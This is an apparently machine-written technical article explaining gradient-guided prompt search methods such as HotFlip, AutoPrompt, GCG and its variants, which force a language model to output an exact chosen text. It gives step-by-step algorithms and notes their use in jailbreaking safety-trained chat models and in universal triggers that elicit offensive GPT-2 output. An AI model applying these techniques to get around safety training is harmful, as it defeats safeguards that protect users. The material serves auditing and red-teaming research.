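# Gradient-guided search for prompts that make a language model produce a given text

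## What it means to force a given completion

A language model is a neural network that takes a text, called a prompt, and continues it with a completion. Gradient-guided prompt search is a family of methods in which a person chooses the exact completion in advance and a program looks for a prompt that makes the model produce it. The program guides its search with gradients, which are calculations of how small changes in the model's input would change its output. Computing them requires access to the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training has adjusted.

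The best-known methods are AutoPrompt, GCG, ARCA and PEZ. Researchers developed most of them for other purposes, such as getting facts out of a model or writing prompts for image generators, and later used them to find prompts that produce one exact text.

### Tokens, probabilities and greedy decoding

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words drawn from a fixed list, the vocabulary V. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and many of these experiments use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token enters the model as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying that vector by a matrix gives the token's embedding, a much shorter vector (768 numbers in the small GPT-2), and the rest of the network uses only embeddings. Finally, the model gives every entry of V a probability of being the next token.

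A decoding method then turns these probabilities into text. One method draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, appends it to the text and repeats. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that this involves no chance, provided that the weights, prompt, decoding settings and numerical environment all stay fixed. Most work on forcing assumes greedy decoding because a prompt then either produces a given text or doesn't. But the numerical environment can differ between machines. If two tokens are almost equally probable at some step, different hardware may round differently and select the other token, so a prompt that worked on one machine can fail on another.

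### The formal problem

Call the target $o$, with tokens $o_1, \dots, o_T$, and the prompt $x$, with $n$ tokens. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, write $f(x)$ for the greedy completion of $x$. The task is then to find an $x$ for which $f(x) = o$. Spelled out, the condition is

$$o_i = \arg\max_{v \in V} \; p(v \mid x, o_1, \dots, o_{i-1}) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } T.$$

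At each step, the target's next token has to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, given the prompt and the part of the target already written. The completion is an exact match only if this holds at every step, so one wrong token out of forty makes it a failure.

The usual way to check a prompt, described in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), is to join the prompt and the target, run the model once over the whole string, and count the target positions where the model ranks the target's token first. A count of T, the number of tokens in the target, means that greedy decoding from the prompt produces the target. One run is enough because, if the first target token ranks first, greedy decoding writes it, and the text so far is then the same text on which the run tested the second token. The same reasoning applies to each later token.

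Finding a prompt is hard because there are so many candidates. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of ten-token GPT-2 prompts as 50,257^10, or about 10^47. There are 2.5 billion prompts of just two tokens, and testing each one takes a separate run of the model.

A solution may not exist. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) borrows the concept of a reachable set from control theory, using it to mean all the outputs that some prompt of at most $k$ tokens can elicit. A successful search proves that its target is in this set, but a failed one proves very little. As Skapars and colleagues note, the prompt may not exist, it may have a different length, or the search may have missed it. He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, did find unreachable texts for an older type of dialogue model. On one synthetic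 task, they could enumerate the inputs by brute force, and no input made the model produce any text on their list of unwanted outputs by greedy decoding.

### Why the methods minimise a loss

Gradients are useful only for quantities that change smoothly, and exact match does not. A tiny shift in the prompt's embeddings changes the probabilities slightly, but the most probable token almost always stays the same, so the completion does too. Occasionally a different token becomes the most probable, and the completion changes abruptly. Exact match therefore has a gradient of zero nearly everywhere and no gradient at the points where it changes. It also gives the same score to a prompt that narrowly fails and one that is nowhere near working.

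A separate difficulty is that the input consists of discrete tokens. Gradient descent can make an image slightly darker, but it can't move a token slightly from "cat" towards "dog". He and Glass tested the effect of this on 500 ordinary responses that their dialogue model had already given, running gradient descent on the input as if it were continuous. They could force 95% of the responses with free embeddings and 63.4% with input vectors pushed towards one-hot form, but none once they rounded those vectors to real words.

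The search methods differ in how they deal with the discrete input. For the output they share one remedy, which is to replace the exact condition with the target loss, the negative log probability of the target given the prompt:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(o_i \mid x, o_1, \dots, o_{i-1}).$$

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) minimise this summed form in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Jones and colleagues maximise its negative. He and Glass divide the sum by the number of target tokens. For a given target, this does not change which prompt is best, but it greatly changes what a reported loss of, say, 1.0 means.

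The loss is a stand-in, and it can part company with exact match in both directions. Take two prompts and a target of three tokens:

| Probabilities of the target's tokens | Rivals | Joint probability | Summed target loss | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | each target token is the largest at its step | 0.12 | 2.12 | yes |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.45 | another token has 0.5 at the last step | 0.36 | 1.01 | no |

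The second prompt has less than half the loss of the first and still fails. A greedy completion can be quite improbable as a whole. In a worked example in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the four-token greedy output has a joint probability of 0.048, or a summed loss of about 3.0, and another output is more probable.

A low enough loss guarantees that greedy decoding produces the target. The target's joint probability is a product of token probabilities, none larger than 1, so each is at least as large as the product. If the product exceeds 0.5, every target token has more than half the probability at its step and is therefore the most probable token. Jones and colleagues state this guarantee and add that in practice they often found matches at far lower probabilities. The guarantee holds when the summed loss is below 0.69, which is an average below 0.043 per token for a sixteen-token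 target. The probability threshold cannot be any lower in general, because *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) constructs, for any probability up to one half, a model whose most probable output has that probability but is missed by greedy decoding, which picks a different token at the first step.

The loss can mislead a search across the wide range between guaranteed success and failure. In the failing example above, raising the first token from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.095 but doesn't change the output. Raising the last token from 0.45 to 0.49, while its rival falls to 0.46, lowers the loss by only 0.085 but makes the output match the target. He and Glass addressed this by reducing the weight of any target token that already ranks first, so that the search focuses on the tokens that don't. Skapars and colleagues use an objective for text that follows the exact condition more closely.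 It subtracts the target token's probability from the leading token's at each step and adds up the differences. The first row of the table scores 0 on this measure and the second scores 0.05.

In experiments too, a low loss isn't enough to establish how often a search produced the text. Zou and colleagues count a search for a fixed string as successful only if the model outputs exactly that string, and report the loss as a secondary measure. When they ran AutoPrompt against two chat models, it ended with a loss of 0.5 and a match rate of 25% on one, and a loss of 0.9 and a match rate of 3% on the other. The losses are probably averages per token, since the strings had sixteen tokens on average.

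### Asking the model to repeat the text

A prompt that contains the target text and an instruction to repeat it trivially solves the problem as stated so far. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to an earlier definition of memorisation, under which a model has memorised a training text if any prompt elicits it. A model that is good at repeating will output whatever text it is given, so every text would count as memorised.

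Researchers have excluded copying in several ways. Jones and colleagues require that the prompt and target share no tokens. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which searched for prompts that elicit facts, did not allow prompts to contain proper nouns or correct answers from the training data, to stop the search from "cheating". Schwarzschild and colleagues allow shared tokens but require a prompt shorter than the target. They divide the target's length by the length of the shortest prompt that elicits it, and count a value above 1 as memorisation.

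These rules leave gaps. GPT-2's vocabulary has separate tokens for many words with and without a leading space, so a ban on shared tokens may not keep a target word out of the prompt. The length rule allows prompts such as "count from 1 to 1000", which elicit a long text that the model can work out without having stored it; Schwarzschild and colleagues concede that such cases fall in a grey area. The rules also make the search harder by different amounts, so success rates under different rules, or with and without a rule, can't be compared fairly.

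### Forcing and recovery

Inverting a language model can mean either forcing or recovery. Forcing means finding any prompt that produces the target. Recovery means finding a particular prompt, either the one that originally produced the target or a hidden trigger that someone trained the model to respond to. *PTP* (2026) defines prompt inversion through the set of all prompts whose outputs match the given text within some tolerance. Any prompt in this set is enough for forcing, but not necessarily for recovery.

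The set of prompts that force a given completion is usually large. Greedy decoding assigns each prompt exactly one completion of a given length. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10^47 ten-token prompts but only about 10^14 three-token completions, so on average about 10^33 prompts share each completion. For such a short target, a reader cannot tell from the text alone which prompt produced it. If the target is longer than the prompt, there are more possible targets than prompts, so most targets have no prompt of that length that produces them.

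Skapars and colleagues say the objective should be zero for the true prompt and above zero for every other prompt. Their objective for greedy text meets only the first condition, so a search can reach zero with the wrong prompt. They expect an objective built on the model's output probabilities, when these are available, to meet both conditions, because different inputs produce different internal states in the model.

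### What an auditor can do with a forcing prompt

Jones and colleagues wanted to find failures before a model's release. Some failures are too rare to turn up in ordinary testing, and some come from prompts that no person would think to try. A search needs only a description of the unwanted output. Using their method, they found, for instance, that GPT-2 completes "Florida governor" with "Rick Scott", which was no longer true. Owners of copyrighted text can use forcing to test whether a model has memorized it. Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that if a prompt makes a model write out a passage much longer than the prompt, the model must have stored the passage in its weights.

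In both cases the prompt is evidence of what the model can produce, but much weaker evidence of what it will produce in use. He and Glass found that the inputs from their unconstrained searches were usually ungrammatical and unlikely to come from real users, and they ran further searches in which the input had to be plausible text. The difference between what a model can and will produce matters most when someone accuses a company's model of having written a harmful text, a case that Skapars and colleagues discuss. A forcing prompt would show only that the model could have written it.

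These searches require the model's weights, so outsiders can run them only on models with published weights, while developers can also use them to audit their own systems. Someone who can only send prompts to a model has to use other techniques, such as the one in *PTP*, which trains a second model to predict prompts from responses.

### Where the methods came from

This line of work began in December 2017 with *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which aimed to make a news classifier err by changing a few characters. It used the gradient with respect to the one-hot input to estimate the effect of every possible swap at once, without a separate run of the model for each. By September 2018, He and Glass were using gradients to make a model produce fixed sentences. They went through the input one position at a time and tested the 100 replacements that the gradient ranked highest.

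In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (August 2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked for a single token sequence that pushes a model towards a chosen prediction whatever input accompanies it. For text generation, they settled for outputs with similar content instead of one exact text. They reasoned that a good language model continues the user's own words, so no trigger can produce the same text after every input. In AutoPrompt (October 2020), Shin and colleagues used a variant of the same search to draw facts and sentiment labels out of models that fill in a blank.

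A second branch kept the search continuous for longer. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues designed GBDA to fool classifiers (*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, April 2021). It optimises a probability distribution over tokens at each position. Wen, Goldblum and colleagues used PEZ to write prompts for image generators and for classification (*Hard Prompts Made Easy*, February 2023). PEZ maintains free vectors and replaces each with the nearest real token's embedding whenever it computes a gradient.

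Jones and colleagues introduced ARCA in March 2023, starting from the exact-output problem. Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in July 2023 to attack safety-trained chat models. GCG closely resembles AutoPrompt, but it considers replacements at all positions in each step, while AutoPrompt chooses one position beforehand. Both papers used GBDA and AutoPrompt as baselines, and the GCG paper added PEZ, so all three were tested on a task they were not designed for. SODA, which Skapars and colleagues introduced in 2025, returns to continuous optimization and aims to recover the original prompt.

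## How a gradient ranks possible token replacements

Many of these searches try to lower the target loss by changing one prompt token at a time. A twenty-token prompt for GPT-2 has about a million single-token swaps (20 positions times 50,257 tokens), too many to test one by one. HotFlip, universal triggers, AutoPrompt, ARCA and GCG all use the same approximation to narrow the choice. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) rebuild more than 15 search algorithms in one software framework and describe the first four of these methods as the line of work that led to GCG.

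### The first-order estimate

Suppose that token $u$ stands at some position in the prompt and the search is considering token $v$ instead. Let $e_u$ and $e_v$ be their embeddings, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at this position, which lists how fast the loss rises as each coordinate increases. If the embedding moves by a small step $d$, the loss changes by about $d \cdot g$, the sum of each coordinate's movement times its rate. Swapping $u$ for $v$ is a step of $e_v - e_u$, so the predicted change is

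$$L(v) - L(u) \approx (e_v - e_u) \cdot g.$$

A negative value predicts that the swap will lower the loss. The estimate is called first-order because it approximates the loss by its tangent plane at $e_u$, ignoring curvature.

HotFlip arrives at the same number from the one-hot vector. Ebrahimi and colleagues write a swap as a vector with −1 at the old token, +1 at the new one and 0 elsewhere, and multiply it by the gradient with respect to the one-hot input $x$. Because the embedding is the one-hot vector times the embedding matrix, the chain rule gives the gradient's entry for token $v$ as

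$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v} = e_v \cdot g.$$

The one-hot gradient is therefore a list of dot products, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the estimate above is the entry for $v$ minus the entry for $u$. At a given position, the entry for $u$ is the same for every candidate, so sorting the tokens by their own entries gives the same order as sorting them by the estimate.

The subtraction does matter when a method compares swaps at different positions, because each position has its own current token. HotFlip keeps the subtraction because it looks for the best swap anywhere in the text, while GCG can leave it out because it makes a separate shortlist for each position. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, list the type of gradient as a difference between AutoPrompt, which uses embedding gradients, and GCG, which uses one-hot gradients, but by this algebra the two rank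 the tokens identically.

One backward pass gives $g$ at every position of the prompt. The dot products can then be computed with one matrix multiplication, which Wallace and colleagues found took less computation than a forward pass for every model they considered. One forward pass and one backward pass are therefore enough to score all million swaps.

HotFlip relied on these scores without checking them. To make several edits, it added up the predicted changes and recomputed the gradient after each edit. This fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of texts. Inaccurate estimates did little harm because any wrong label counted as a success, but they matter much more in a search for one exact text.

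### A case where the top-ranked token is the worst

A small example shows how badly the ranking can go wrong. Let embeddings have two coordinates and let the loss be $x^2 + (y - 0.5)^2$. The current token lies at (1, 0), where the loss is 1.25 and the gradient is (2, −1). The vocabulary offers three other tokens:

| Candidate | Step from (1, 0) | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
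| a = (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| b = (1, 2) | (0, 2) | −2 | +2 |
| c = (−3, 0) | (−4, 0) | −8 | +8 |

The estimate ranks c far ahead of the others, and c is the worst choice of the three. Only a lowers the loss.

For this loss, the true change equals the predicted change plus the squared length of the step, which is 1 for a, 4 for b and 16 for c. Candidate c lies in the same direction as a but four times as far away. The step to a ends at the bottom of the valley in the $x$ direction, while the step to c crosses the valley and climbs the other side. The tilted plane keeps sloping down in that direction, so the predicted loss keeps falling as the step gets longer.

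The usual remedy is to run the model with each of the $k$ best-ranked tokens in place and keep the one with the lowest actual loss. In the example, this selects token c when $k = 1$, raising the loss to 9.25, but finds token a when $k = 3$. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* that $k = 1$ would always be enough if the gradient were accurate.

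### Universal triggers

Wallace and colleagues combined HotFlip's estimate with real tests, and their universal triggers were its first use on a general-purpose text generator, GPT-2. A trigger has to work on many inputs, so the search averages the gradient over a batch of them. It proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a length and fill the trigger with copies of the word "the".
2. Join the trigger to every text in the batch and compute the average gradient at each trigger position.
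3. Shortlist the $k$ tokens with the lowest predicted loss at each position.
4. Go through the positions from left to right, run the model on the shortlisted tokens, and carry forward the few triggers with the lowest loss.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new trigger.

For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues searched for a trigger that would make offensive text likely after any user input. Thirty short hand-written targets were enough, and leaving the user inputs out of the search gave similar results. A trigger found on the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 also worked on the 345-million-parameter version. They also tried a form of gradient descent that moves the embeddings and maps them back to real tokens, but the linear estimate converged faster.

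The trigger loss for text generation adds up $\log(1 - p)$ over the target's tokens, where $p$ is each token's probability, whereas the target loss in later methods uses $-\log p$. Both losses fall as $p$ rises, but they reward different swaps. Raising a token's probability from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers $\log(1 - p)$ by 0.105 and $-\log p$ by 0.011. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers $\log(1 - p)$ by only 0.010 and $-\log p$ by 0.69. The trigger loss thus favours making likely tokens likelier, which suits a search for similar content. A search for an exact match needs $-\log p$ because it gives more reward for raising the probability of unlikely tokens.

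### Why the estimate fails in language models

Taylor's theorem guarantees only that the error becomes negligible, relative to the length of the step, as the step shrinks to zero. A search over tokens cannot take arbitrarily small steps, because even the nearest other token is a fixed distance away and most are further. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) write out the expansion and attribute GCG's poor rankings to this error. Jones and colleagues also observe that first-order estimates get worse with distance, which is one reason ARCA averages gradients taken at several random tokens. Moreover, a model is trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, so nothing in its training pushes the loss to behave simply along the line between two of them.

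The ranking makes this worse by favouring distant tokens. A dot product is the length of the step times the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between them, so a token in a mediocre direction can score well if it is far enough away. *TAO-Attack* (2026) criticises GCG for mixing direction and distance in this way. Ranking by direction alone would not fix the toy example, though, because it would demote b but leave a and c tied, since they lie in the same direction.

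Li, Li and colleagues instead penalise distance by adding $\lambda$ times the length of the step to each predicted change, then reorder the shortlist. In the toy example, the scores become −2 + λ for a, −2 + 2λ for b and −8 + 4λ for c, so a ranks first when λ is above 2.

Wu and colleagues limit distance more strictly in their search for glitch tokens, which a model cannot reliably repeat. Their method, GlitchMiner, estimates scores only for the current token's 32 nearest neighbours and tests the best eight. They argue that AutoPrompt and GCG need large batches of tests because both apply the estimate to tokens too far from the current one for it to be accurate. GlitchMiner found about 10% more glitch tokens than the best earlier detector for the same number of tokens checked. This is weak evidence for their argument, because the earlier detectors relied on patterns in the embeddings and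 differed in much more than the size of the neighbourhood.

### How well the ranking predicts real changes

Li, Li and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of token replacements within GCG's shortlist with their ranking by true change in loss, over 640 samples. Their coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.044 for the gradient alone and 0.285 with the distance penalty.

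Results from whole searches fit these figures. On Llama-2-7B, with 64 tests per step, plain GCG, which draws its tests evenly from the shortlist, ended with an average target loss of 0.350 (probably averaged over tokens as well as test cases). Drawing mostly from the top of the shortlist and skipping prompts already tested lowered the loss only to 0.347. After the distance penalty had reordered the shortlist, the same preference for the top lowered the loss from 0.309 to 0.268. With 512 tests per step, the corrected and plain versions almost tied, at 0.244 and 0.247, so a search can make up for a poor ranking by testing more.

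The gradient may still be useful when the coefficient within the shortlist is near zero, because it may separate good tokens from bad across the whole vocabulary without being able to order the top few hundred that make up the shortlist. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) provide evidence on both ranges in *ADAPT*. They searched for prompts that strongly activate chosen features inside Gemma 2 2B, so their objective was a feature's activation rather than the probability of a text. For 50 features they replayed earlier searches, generated new swaps at each step, and recorded where the gradient had ranked the swaps that helped.

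Among swaps drawn from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens (about 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary), the helpful ones were spread almost evenly over the ranks, but the best ranks supplied a disproportionate share of the total improvement. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, the better-ranked ones helped more often. The gradient therefore worked as a coarse filter that occasionally put an exceptionally good token near the top.

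The gradient also consistently ranked some helpful replacements near the bottom, most of them punctuation and formatting tokens. A cluster of these turned up in a further test that drew replacements from the model's own next-token predictions. The cluster's size is hard to interpret because the model may often predict such tokens, but a search that tests only the tokens the gradient ranks highest would miss them.

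Li, Guo and colleagues tested where in the network linear prediction fails. They randomly changed tokens in optimised prompts for Llama-2-7B-Chat and measured how strongly the loss correlated with the movement of each layer's internal vectors along the gradient. The correlation exceeded 0.8 after the 14th of the model's 32 layers. When they examined single positions at a middle layer, the correlation was high at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first target token, and very weak at the tokens that the search was changing. A linear estimate thus seems to work much better late in the network than at the input, where the search has to use it.

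### Whether the gradient is worth computing

Because the ranking is so noisy, a search might do as well by choosing at random which replacements to test. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) cites Andriushchenko (2023), who suggests that random search can perform adequately in many settings, given enough time. The version tested in the 2024 paper is essentially GCG without the gradient. At each step, it draws a batch of random single-token replacements, tests them, and keeps the best.

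The gradient takes so little compute that it is worth using even if it helps only slightly. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, call it "by no means an accurate estimation" of the resulting loss. They also note that GCG ranks its candidates with one forward and one backward pass, then uses 512 forward passes for testing. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so dropping the gradient would free enough compute for only three more tests per step. Better-ranked tokens helped more often across Gemma's whole vocabulary, so the ranking seems more useful than three extra random tests. Random search has a clearer advantage when gradients are unavailable.

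Modifying the gradient gave stronger evidence that it helps rank replacements. Each block of a transformer, the type of network used in these models, copies its input forward and adds the result of a computation. The gradient flows back along both routes, and Li, Guo and colleagues found that the two contributions pointed in conflicting directions in most blocks. They halved the contribution from the computations but left the loss and the testing unchanged, so only the ranking differed. On 100 target strings for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the exact-match rate rose from 54% to 72%, and on Mistral-7B-Instruct it rose from 73% to 93%. When they weakened the copied contribution instead, the rate on Llama fell to zero.

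These Llama runs tested only 20 swaps per step, taken from the top four tokens at each position, so they depended heavily on the ranking. Plain GCG, which tested its usual 512 swaps per step, reached a 60% match rate on the same model and took 85 minutes per prompt, compared with three minutes for these runs. The repaired ranking therefore raised the match rate more than testing about 25 times as many swaps did.

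*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) instead uses a less accurate gradient to avoid the backward pass. A separately trained predictor estimates the gradient from the model's internal state during the forward pass. The search still tests candidate swaps before choosing one, so the estimate only has to place enough useful tokens among the top $k$.

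## Replacing one token at a time with AutoPrompt and GCG

AutoPrompt and GCG are both coordinate searches, which improve a prompt by changing the token at one position while the others stay fixed. Both use the gradient to rank replacement tokens, then run the model to test the best-ranked ones. At each step, AutoPrompt tests replacements at one position, while GCG tests them across all positions.

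### AutoPrompt

Shin and colleagues designed AutoPrompt for masked language models such as BERT, which fill in a blank in a text instead of continuing it. They wanted to find out which facts these models had learned in training. Earlier researchers had tested this with handwritten sentences such as "Obama was born in ___", but a model may have learned a fact and still fill in the blank incorrectly because of how the sentence is worded. AutoPrompt searches for wording that produces the correct answer more often.

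The search covered 41 relations, such as the link between a person and a place of birth, with up to 1,000 known facts for each. A prompt consisted of the subject's name, five or seven "trigger" tokens and the blank. All subjects in a relation shared the same trigger tokens, which started out as copies of the token that marks a blank. The search then repeated four steps:

1. Choose one trigger position.
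2. Compute the gradient at that position on a batch of facts, and shortlist the $k$ tokens with the largest predicted increase in the log probability of the correct answers.
3. Put each shortlisted token in place and run the model on a second batch of facts.
4. Keep the token that makes the correct answers most probable.

After each round, Shin and colleagues scored the prompt on facts not used in the search, and they kept the prompt that scored best across all rounds. With seven trigger tokens, BERT ranked the right answer first for 43.3% of facts, compared with 31.1% for handwritten prompts.

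AutoPrompt's search needs only a different objective to make a model produce a given text. It minimises the target loss over all the tokens of one target, instead of raising the probability of one missing word across a batch of facts. Shin and colleagues expected it to be trivial to extend their method to models that continue text, but they also called their greedy search "sometimes brittle".

### GCG step by step

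GCG stands for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It works on a prompt in which some positions are open to change and the rest are fixed. When Zou and colleagues used it to force exact strings from chat models, the open positions made up the user's entire message, and the fixed ones held the formatting that a chat model expects around a message. Each step of the search goes as follows:

1. Run the model forward and backward once to get the one-hot gradient of the target loss at every open position.
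2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradient entries.
3. Make $B$ copies of the current prompt. In each copy, pick an open position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all $B$ copies and compute the exact target loss of each.
5. Adopt the copy with the lowest loss as the new prompt.

Zou and colleagues used 20 open positions, $k = 256$, $B = 512$ and 500 steps. The shortlists therefore hold 20 × 256 = 5,120 candidates, and each step tests about a tenth of them. The draws are independent, so some repeat, and 512 draws yield about 487 different swaps on average. A full search makes 256,000 tests. *Talking Nonsense* (2024), a later study of the gibberish prompts that such searches produce, used the same total, with 256 tests in each of 1,000 steps. The tests account for most of the compute, which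 is why Zhao and colleagues screen candidates with a smaller model first.

In step 5, the published procedure compares the copies only with one another, not with the current prompt. If every tested swap makes the prompt worse, GCG adopts the least harmful one and the loss rises. The final prompt may not be the best one found, so a program should store the best prompt it has seen. The procedure also allows the current token to appear on the shortlist for its position. A copy can then be identical to the current prompt, in which case the loss can't rise in that step.

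### Why testing all positions helps

Zou and colleagues ran AutoPrompt and GCG with the same $k$, number of tests per step and number of steps, and GCG produced the exact target far more often. A likely reason is that some positions offer much better swaps than others, and AutoPrompt picks a position at each step before testing any swaps.

Suppose that only two of the 20 positions have swaps that lower the loss, and that 25 of the 256 shortlisted tokens at each of them do so. If AutoPrompt picks positions at random, it picks one of these two in 10% of its steps. In the other 90%, none of the swaps it tests lowers the loss. GCG draws 512 swaps from all 5,120, of which 50 are helpful, so about 99% of its steps include at least one helpful swap. Spreading the tests across positions would hardly matter if every position had the same mix of good and bad swaps.

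The settings may have widened the gap. At a single position, a shortlist of 256 tokens allows only 256 different replacements to test. If the AutoPrompt runs drew 512 candidates from such a shortlist, at least half were repeats.

GCG also did better than AutoPrompt in a newer comparison that limits compute instead of the number of steps. *Claudini* (2026), in which AI agents develop new search methods, also tests 33 existing methods on targets of ten random tokens, with 15-token prompts and a limit of 10^17 FLOPs per search. GCG reached a lower loss than AutoPrompt on all five models, with an overall average of 4.43 against 9.24. The paper defines the loss as a sum over the target's tokens, but these figures are probably averages per token, because they are very low for a sum over ten random tokens.

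### Prompts that no single swap improves

A coordinate search can get stuck at a local minimum, a prompt that no single swap improves even though better prompts exist. Suppose that a prompt contains the words "New York" and would work better with "Los Angeles":

| Words in the prompt | Target loss |
|---|---|
| New York | 2.0 |
| New Angeles | 2.6 |
| Los York | 3.1 |
| Los Angeles | 0.9 |

Reaching the better prompt takes two swaps, and whichever comes first makes the prompt worse, so a search that accepts only improvements will never leave "New York". GCG as published might leave it if "New Angeles" were the best prompt it tested in one step and it then tried "Los" in the next. But even a swap on the shortlist has only about a 10% chance of being among the 512 draws, and GCG may well change something else first.

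A search can stop improving before it reaches a local minimum, because it may not have tested the swaps that would help. To confirm that no single swap would improve a 20-token GPT-2 prompt, one would have to test about a million swaps. That takes as many model runs as nearly 2,000 steps of GCG, or four searches of the usual length.

Cardoso and colleagues ran into this problem when they used GCG to activate features inside Gemma 2 2B. Prompts they optimised in parallel often ended with very different losses, so many of the searches must have stopped well short of the best prompt. Their method, ADAPT, keeps ten prompts in three groups, each started from a separate search. Each group has places reserved for its own best prompts. The other places go to the most improved prompts from any group, up to a cap for each group, so that variations on one early success can't crowd out the rest. Local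 minima may be a bigger problem for features than for forcing, because a feature can be inactive on most prompts, while a target always has some probability.

Another remedy is to replace tokens at random after a certain number of steps without progress. When adjusting settings no longer helped, the AI agents in *Claudini* wrote methods that do this. In one refinement, the search returns to its best state so far before each random replacement. In another, it runs until it settles, changes a few tokens, searches again briefly and keeps the result only if it is better.

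### Sensitivity to the starting prompt

If a search can get stuck, its result depends on where it starts. GCG usually starts from a row of exclamation marks. Jia, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, started it from rows of four different punctuation marks and found that the loss fell at different speeds. They tested this on only one case, so the result doesn't show how much the start usually matters. The loss fell faster still when they started from a prompt already optimised for another target. But their targets shared some wording, so this may help less when targets are unrelated.

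Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) compared starting points for GCG in a larger experiment, reported in *Prompts have evil twins*. They had the chat model Vicuna-7B write 100 texts in response to each of 100 ordinary instructions, then used GCG to look for a prompt that made each set of texts probable. GCG began with arbitrary tokens in one version and with a prompt that GPT-4 had suggested after reading the texts in the other. They then measured how closely the model's outputs under each optimised prompt resembled its outputs under the original instruction.

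Starting GCG from GPT-4's suggestions gave a closer match than starting from arbitrary tokens for 90% of the instructions. The suggestions by themselves did about as well as the prompts that GCG found from arbitrary tokens, but GCG improved on them in 92% of cases. They seem to have given the search a better region to start in.

This advantage may be smaller when the target is one fixed text. GPT-4 can guess a related prompt from a hundred answers to the same instruction, but it has no such clues in a string of random tokens. For a target like that, a simple precaution is to run several searches from different starts and keep the best result, although this multiplies the compute.

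### Prompts that change when written as text

GCG searches over tokens, but people normally enter prompts as text. A program called a tokeniser then converts the text back into tokens, and it may split the text differently. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) gives an example in which two tokens spell "consistent", but the tokeniser encodes the word as a single token. The model then receives a different input from the one whose loss the search measured, so it may not produce the target.

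*Look It Up* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) measured how often this happens in text written by Llama 2 7B. It typically affected fewer than 0.3% of tokens, but 33.6% of 200-token texts contained at least one affected token. At the same rate per token, about 4% of 20-token prompts would change. The figure for optimised prompts is probably higher, because a search can put any two tokens side by side, while a model trained on tokenised text mostly writes combinations that a tokeniser would produce.

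The usual safeguard is a filter. As *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, GCG turns each candidate into text and back into tokens, and discards any whose tokens have changed. If every candidate in a batch fails, GCG keeps them all so that the search doesn't run out of candidates, but this can let through a prompt that works only as a token sequence. The check should also include the text around the prompt, because a tokeniser may merge the prompt's last characters with whatever follows.

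An auditor who has the model's weights can feed in the tokens directly and skip the filter, which leaves more candidates to choose from. But if the resulting prompt's tokens change when converted to text and back, the prompt shows how the model responds to an input that no user could type.

### What later variants change

Most later variants keep GCG's loop and change one part of it. The name "I-GCG" refers to two different methods. Jia and colleagues gave it to their own method, which *Claudini* lists as MC-GCG. *Claudini* instead uses "I-GCG" for the method that Li, Guo and colleagues called GCG-LSGM-LILA.

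Jia and colleagues change several tokens per step. They test single swaps as GCG does, sort them by loss, and build combinations from the best swap alone, the best two together, the best three, and so on. If two swaps affect the same position, the one added later overwrites the other. They then test the combinations, since swaps that help separately may not help together, and keep the one with the lowest loss. The best single swap is one of the options, so the step never ends with a higher loss than plain GCG would have reached by testing the same single swaps.

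This method can sometimes escape a local minimum. In the example above, it could jump from "New York" to "Los Angeles" in one step if "Los" and "Angeles" were the two best swaps it had tested. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, combining swaps reduced the average number of steps from 510 to 418. Each search stopped when it succeeded or after 1,000 steps, and success did not require an exact match.

*Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) adds momentum to the gradient that ranks the candidate tokens. Each step multiplies the gradient information from the previous step by a fixed weight and adds it to the new gradient. Successive prompts differ by only one token, so their gradients should be similar, and adding them can cancel out some of the errors specific to one prompt. A token then ranks highly if it has looked promising for several steps in a row. Older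 gradients become less relevant as the prompt changes, which limits how much weight they should get.

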